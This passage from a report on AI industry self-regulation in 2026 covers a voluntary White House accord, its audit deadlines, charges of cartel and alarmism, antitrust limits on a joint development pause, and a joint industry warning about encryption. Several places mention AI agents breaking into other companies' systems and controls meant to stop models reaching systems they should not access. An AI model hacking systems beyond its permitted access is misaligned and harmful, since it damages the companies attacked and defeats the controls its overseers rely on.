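The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that falsely told customers it had carried out the commitments might still face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law, but for the false statement, not for the missing controls. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

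Huang and Amodei could both sign the accord, despite their disagreement about AI risk, because it includes no estimate of how likely a disaster is and no request to slow development. Fifteen days before the accord, Huang had dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "not grounded on science". Amodei had just called for slower development. The accord does list hacking by AI models as something to prevent, a goal that was hard to dispute after the summer's breaches.

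### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates. CNA (2026) reports the dates, citing a White House statement that lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
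| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These are real improvements on the September text, which had no dates. By February outsiders will be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its committee has met. (The same statement included a reassurance about cryptography, which the companies and officials repeated together.)

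The auditors' job is harder than it appears from the dates. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. For example, two companies might each stage 1,000 attempts by a model to reach a system it should not access.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts the company intends to stop | 60 per cent | 99 per cent |
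| Attempts stopped | 620 | 970 |
| Attempts missed | 380 | 30 |
| Do the controls operate as intended? | Yes | No |

Company A passes and Company B fails, although Company A's controls miss more than twelve times as many attempts. A common minimum would solve this. If every company had to stop at least 95 per cent of attempts, Company A would fail and Company B would pass. But the White House described the standards due in January as "minimum internal standards", which could mean either one minimum for all six companies or six different ones. The outside auditors of US chemical companies had a similar problem, because the industry's code required no particular level of performance.

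The companies must also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could usefully spend that month learning how a company's systems work. But the auditor might also help write the standards, and would then be judging its own advice.

### The charges of cartel and alarmism

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he objected that a few companies were writing the rules for AI and might be protecting their own interests, but he did not deny that rules are needed.

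Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but his later conduct fits what he wrote. In November, Cohere signed the Paris Call with OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit reports that signatories agreed to disclose their frontier models' capabilities and risks and to follow common technical standards. A company that opposed safety rules in principle would have had little reason to sign.

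The plan for the Authority partly supports both sides of this argument. If Meta and developers of open models escape the first assessments, the early costs will fall on the founders, which would be unusual for a cartel. But those other developers may later have to meet standards they had no part in writing. For example, Anthropic could easily meet a requirement to keep control of a model after its release, because customers use its models through its own service, but no developer of open models could. The founders could benefit from such a rule even if they sincerely thought it necessary.

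Huang complained on 14 September that the warnings are irresponsible. By then, two AI researchers had resigned and warned of the industry's risks. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Trump has called warnings about AI "hoaxes".

Huang has a strong case if he means that nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from past data. His case is much weaker if the charge extends to everything the Authority would cover, because AI agents had already broken into other companies' systems. His company also sells the chips that a slowdown would affect. The researchers who resigned gave up jobs in a booming industry, which is evidence that their alarm is sincere, but they could still be wrong about the size of the danger.

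### Whether voluntary rules forestall law

Other critics expect self-regulation to be too weak. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, a proposal from the US advocacy group ARI, argues that developers should contribute their expertise, but that those who might gain from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. It calls for mandatory standards under government authority, partly because developers have gone back on some earlier safety commitments.

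A voluntary scheme can also make a binding one less likely, because legislators may feel that somebody is already dealing with the problem. The administration has presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord was signed, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

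Supporters reply that a voluntary scheme can start immediately and later serve as a draft for a law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

A strong law might not have passed even without the accord. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Wiblin thinks strong rules would struggle to win that many votes, but he sees signs that some narrower measures could, including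 compulsory reporting of incidents to Congress and protection for whistleblowers. If the accord prevents any law from passing, it will probably be one of these narrower measures.

The companies wrote in the accord that they are committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required", so such a bill, if it required the same four layers, should add little to their costs apart from paperwork and the risk of penalties. If they opposed it on the grounds that the accord was working, the critics would have good evidence that the accord was delaying regulation. That charge would look much weaker if the companies supported the bill, as Anthropic supported California's SB 53.

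The federal testing centre is poorly equipped to act as an outside check. According to an Associated Press report, Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring it more money and attention.

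### Antitrust limits on joint action

The Authority could probably accredit auditors or standardise incident reports with little legal risk. The risk would be far greater if it told its members to stop building better models, which some people in the industry now want. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea.

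Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower figures mean better predictions, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value. He did not propose a value or a starting date.

Felstead includes a joint pause in development among the useful forms of safety cooperation, along with testing each other's models and pooling computing power. To an antitrust lawyer, such a pause is an agreement among competitors not to improve their products beyond a fixed point. US courts have generally refused to accept public safety as an excuse for agreements not to compete. Felstead suggests that Congress or the regulators create safe harbours, defined kinds of cooperation that companies could undertake without fear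 of an antitrust case. Until 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines acknowledging that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers.

The Authority therefore lost some legal protection as well as credibility when it lost federal oversight. The SEC's supervision protects much of FINRA's rule-making from antitrust suits, because a public agency has approved the rules. A private group of three companies lacks that protection. A common limit on development, the most ambitious safety measure, would also look the most like Gomez's cartel.

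One company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. This involves no agreement with competitors, but they can overtake the company.

### Evidence that would separate overstatement from understatement

Both of the critics' fears can be justified for the same organisation, and an overall score might hide that. Suppose the Authority assesses 40 models, half of them from its founders, and independent testers later examine all 40.

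| | Founders' models | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Models assessed | 20 | 20 |
| Dangerous models that independent testers find | 5 | 5 |
| Dangerous models that the Authority reports | 1 | 9 |

If the Authority reports ten dangerous models and the testers also find ten, its total is right, but it could still have understated the danger from its founders' products and overstated the danger from everyone else's. Checking for this requires results for each company and testers whom the founders neither choose nor pay.

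Private records would be the most direct evidence of motive, as they were against the tobacco companies. AI companies' internal estimates of the danger should be lower than their public ones if they are exaggerating it, and higher if they are understating it. Such documents usually emerge only through lawsuits or leaks, often decades later.

The companies' sacrifices are easier to see. A standard that delays a founding company's model or makes the company pay for expensive repairs is unlikely to be just a way to hold back competitors. A standard that every founder already meets when it takes effect deserves more suspicion, though the founders might simply have been careful from the start.

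### Two letters that needed no company's consent

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from AI employees to the US government, had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month and later passed 1,200. The employees wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this research, but did not ask for a pause.

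No company had to approve the text, and an employee who disliked it could stay away without stopping anyone else. The signatories still had to agree on a single request, and they chose a mild one. They also published 76 personal comments, which reveal how much they disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* picks out several:

- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes that they will not become excessive.
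- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.
- John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in his comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Readers could not have guessed from the joint text alone that it covered both Gao's position and Sawyer's. The published comments show that difference, as published dissent could in the invented body of six members.

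The letter is good evidence that many people close to the technology are worried, but it is not a survey, and it is much weaker evidence of how worried the average employee is. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated had little reason to sign, and only about one signatory in fifteen left a comment. The letter is also not completely separate from the companies' own messages, since Amodei, Pachocki and other senior executives signed it. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it.

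In October a group of scientists published a letter asking for a registry of AI incidents. The employees had wanted a way to slow development if that became necessary, and a registry would help everyone judge whether it had. Its records would strengthen Huang's case if serious incidents stayed rare while the use of AI agents grew, and Amodei's if they increased faster than use.

A registry's value depends on who must report to it. If only careful companies take part, they will appear to have the most accidents. The Authority also plans rules for incident reports, but nobody has announced whether the public could read those reports.

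### The five questions

1. Who pays? Industry would probably pay for the Authority, as it does for FINRA. Under the accord each company hires its own auditor, which might lose a valuable client if it were too strict.

2. Who chooses what is studied? The Authority would decide which models need assessment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking, and leaves each company to design its own controls.

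3. Who can block publication? The accord's auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish what they find. The founders of the Authority have not announced any rules on publication.

4. Who can see the raw data? An auditor would need access to a company's models and records to do its work, but the accord does not specify how much. The federal testing centre might see some of the same material, although it has stopped telling the public what it finds.

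5. What happens to a member that fails or breaks ranks? The accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, and the Authority's powers are unknown. A signatory can criticise the others openly, since nothing in the four commitments forbids it. The outside backstop is weak for as long as the testing centre has little money and Congress has not passed a law that the president will sign.

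## The joint warning on encryption, December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to replace much of the encryption that protects the internet. Earlier that day the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own secrets, had warned of a "significant threat" to encryption. It had also issued a separate statement with two other government bodies denying that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Unlike the tobacco, chemical and oil companies, which had used their joint bodies to play down or hide a danger, these eight companies warned of one, but outsiders could not see the evidence for it.

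### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* lists online banking, email and messaging apps among the services that depend on it. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its maker.

Most of these systems rely on a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Anyone can multiply 53 by 59 to get 3,127, but finding the two numbers from 3,127 alone takes longer. If the product is hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can find them in a useful time on today's computers. RSA, the oldest widely used system, depends on this problem. Elliptic curve cryptography, which depends on a different problem, is the default in modern browsers and phones, according to *Tech giants join U.S.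 in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026). People trust both systems mainly because decades of attempts to break them have failed, so AI models that are good at mathematics are a concern even before they find a weakness.

Quantum computers, which are still largely experimental, could in theory solve both problems. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore published post-quantum standards based on problems that mathematicians think even quantum computers can't solve. Two of these standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

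Organisations can't safely wait for a working attack before they switch encryption, even if that attack is years away. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which spies collect encrypted data today and hope to read it in future. Suppose a spy copies a hospital record sent in December 2026 that should stay private until 2041. If someone learns to break the old encryption in 2035, the spy can read the record six years too early. Upgrading in 2034 would not help, because the spy would already have the copy.

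### The texts of 2 and 3 December

| | NSA notice | Three-agency statement | Eight companies' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Owners, operators and vendors of the most sensitive government networks | Industry and the public | Organisations in general |
| AI discoveries | AI companies have disclosed some that affect encryption now in use | The same | No mention |
| Size of the threat | "Significant", together with quantum computing | Not "immediate and widespread" | No mention |
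| Request | "Immediately accelerate" the move | Upgrade "expeditiously" | Move to NIST's standards "as soon as possible" |

The NSA's wording comes from the Hindustan Times article *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, and from Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The other two texts are short enough to read in full.

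The government's two texts sound contradictory but are compatible, and the joint statement is less reassuring than it first seems. In it, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director's office denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. Their denial would still be true if attackers could already break a few systems, or if they could break most systems in three years. The agencies also called this their "current assessment" and applied it only to recent advances in AI, whereas the NSA's "significant threat" included quantum computers.

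The companies endorsed the calmer of the two government texts. The version of their statement that OpenAI published links to the three-agency statement, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls "more anodyne" than the NSA's notice. The only urgent language in the companies' statement is the phrase "as soon as possible."

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was much blunter on X the same day. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he wrote. "Yes, it's a big deal." Asked which systems were at risk, he said people should assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was (Oreskovic, 2026, *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies urge*). Other users replied that the government had just denied any immediate and widespread threat.

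Outsiders can test Prince's advice against the NSA's guidance. In it, the NSA suggests that larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap where an operator can't yet upgrade. The agency probably wouldn't recommend longer keys for military networks if it thought RSA was completely broken, though this doesn't rule out a weakness in shorter keys or in elliptic curves. The NSA also tells operators to remove several methods common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. The government had never approved those methods for its most sensitive systems, so this instruction isn't evidence of a new flaw.

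On 3 December, officials met six signatories of the White House accord to discuss its deadlines. According to a White House statement quoted by CNA, the officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three of the six (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) had signed the call for faster migration the day before.

AI companies repeated the agencies' assessment as the government's own view, but the repetition adds almost no evidence, because the agencies had reached their assessment "in consultation with" the companies that made the discoveries. If those companies had misjudged their findings, the government's assessment could have included the same mistake, and AI companies could then have repeated it. Outsiders heard the reassurance from several organizations, but those organizations may all have relied on the same few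 people.

### Published papers and undisclosed findings

On 30 November, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, with results found by an unreleased version of its Claude model. One paper describes a method by which a quantum computer could, in theory, solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than known methods do. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that the method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For keys in actual use, it is far slower than existing methods.

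Suppose, for example, that an old method takes n³ steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 10 million × n² steps.

| Key size n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion steps | 10 trillion steps |
| 100 million | 10²⁴ steps | 10²³ steps |

The new method is ten times faster for the enormous key and 10,000 times slower for the small one. Mathematicians may find such a result important, but attackers cannot use it.

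The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 leading cryptographers, examined the work and concluded that it "falls far short" of breaking the two standards. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the main result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards rely on.

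The NSA was probably warning about something other than Anthropic's research. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the notice concerned a different discovery, but declined to say which companies had made it. Matishak and Martin thought the connection with Anthropic's papers was unclear, but two details they report fit the official's account: the NSA referred to several companies, and it left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged. However, Infosecurity Magazine links the notice to Anthropic's research, and the claim that it concerned a different discovery comes from one unnamed official.

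The agencies have not identified the affected systems or explained how serious the weaknesses are. The Standard also cites a report in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recently told colleagues to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He might have said this because OpenAI had found something alarming, or because he was afraid it would.

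### The case for keeping the details secret

Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the people who can fix it before publishing the details. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the NSA lists a joint information sheet on the subject among its guidance. Publishing earlier would help attackers more than defenders, because attackers need only one method that works, while defenders have to protect every system.

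Encryption takes much longer to repair than most software. Organisations must find every place where they use the old methods, and some will have to buy new hardware. An executive order President Trump signed in June sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gives government agencies until 2035 to finish. Responsible companies might therefore have to keep a dangerous discovery secret for years.

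People could also act on the warning without knowing the details. The companies told them which standards to adopt, and the NSA published a checklist that begins with an inventory of existing encryption. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. The experts' advice was the same whether or not the undisclosed findings were serious.

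This secrecy was also much easier to defend than the chemical companies' pledge over vinyl chloride, because the AI companies told the government, and the public got a warning and a remedy.

### What outsiders could not check

The companies' silence did some harm before the warning. Anthropic had sent its drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November, and rumours spread for the next two weeks. *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, in Tom's Hardware, describes how they grew. On 28 November an app developer wrote that an AI company had reportedly cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard this from a few people. Anthropic's papers turned out not to concern RSA. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show".

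Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne thought there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long", since the result did not endanger anyone. He has a point, because Anthropic could have said early on, without helping attackers, that its papers did not concern RSA. But a company that denies one false rumour may seem to confirm the next if it stays silent about it.

Some signatories also make money from the migration. Sabin and Olson expected Cloudflare and others to announce further steps the next day. But the companies did not invent the demand, since Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's own standards already had a deadline of 1 January. Tom's Hardware reports a wider suspicion that AI companies exaggerate what their models can do. Anthropic's announcement is evidence against this, because the company stressed that its results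 had no practical consequences for today's security.

The reassurance deserves at least as much scrutiny as the alarm. If the alarm was exaggerated, organisations will have done necessary work a few years early, at some extra cost. But a bank that relied on a false reassurance might keep using a system that somebody can already break, and might not learn of the mistake until long after thieves had copied its data.

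Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* proposes that independent reviewers publish short, dated assessments that separate what they know from what must stay confidential. Its model is the European Space Agency's reporting on the asteroid 2024 YR4. The agency put the chance of an impact at 2.8 per cent on 18 February 2025 and at 0.001 per cent a week later, and explained the change. A panel like the one that examined Anthropic's papers could inspect the undisclosed findings in private and report whether they threaten anyone now. The panel would still have to word its report carefully, because naming the affected system would tell attackers where to look.

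### Why these companies agreed to warn

Three circumstances appear to have made this warning unusually easy to sign. This is an inference from its text and timing, and the companies have not stated it.

NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so the companies could recommend a remedy as well as describe the danger.

The government had also asked for the change, so each company was endorsing official advice, which carries little legal risk. Supporting a public standard doesn't restrict anyone's output, so it raised fewer concerns under competition law than a joint pause in AI development would.

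The text blamed no signatory's product either. The agencies attributed the discoveries to AI models, and several signatories build such models, but the companies didn't mention AI. A reader who saw only their two sentences would assume the danger came from quantum computers. The summer's breaches, which drew no joint statement of this kind, were different because the companies' own agents were to blame and no standard remedy was available.

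The need for consensus may have weakened even this warning. The companies recommended NIST's algorithms without repeating the doubts about structured lattices that Anthropic, one of the signatories, had published two days earlier. They also left out the NSA's advice to build systems that can change algorithms easily, which would protect users if those doubts proved right. Unlike the invented body of six members, the companies omitted information about the risk rather than lowering an estimate of it. They may have done so only to keep the statement short.

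They may also have signed because their private briefings frightened them, and Prince's posts suggest that he at least was worried. Since the remedy, the official request and the absence of blame were all present, we can't tell from this case which of them mattered most. A joint warning about a flaw in the signatories' own models, issued before anyone had a fix, would be much stronger evidence that companies can be candid in joint statements.

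### The five questions

1. Who pays? No standing body issued the statement, so there is no budget to examine. Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed it, but they did so under their own names, alongside three companies from outside the Forum. The cost of migration falls on every organisation that uses the old encryption, and some of them will pay signatories for help.

2. Who chooses what is studied? AI companies decide whether to use their models to look for weaknesses in encryption. If OpenAI's researchers followed Chen's instruction, the company stopped looking, and outsiders can't judge whether that made anyone safer.

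3. Who can block publication? Each company could presumably have refused to sign, though the signatories haven't explained how they agreed on the wording. The companies that made the undisclosed discoveries control the details together with the government, and the agencies' statement gives no date for releasing them.

4. Who can see the raw data? Anyone can read Anthropic's four papers. Only the companies concerned, the government and the people they choose to brief can see the other findings.

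5. What happens to a member that fails or breaks ranks? The signatories promised only to support the migration, so it would be hard to show that one had failed. Prince spoke more strongly than the joint text on the day it appeared, and his company remained a signatory. The government can enforce deadlines on its own agencies. But because no standing body is responsible for the statement, nobody has a duty to correct it if the danger turns out to be larger or smaller than the companies believed.
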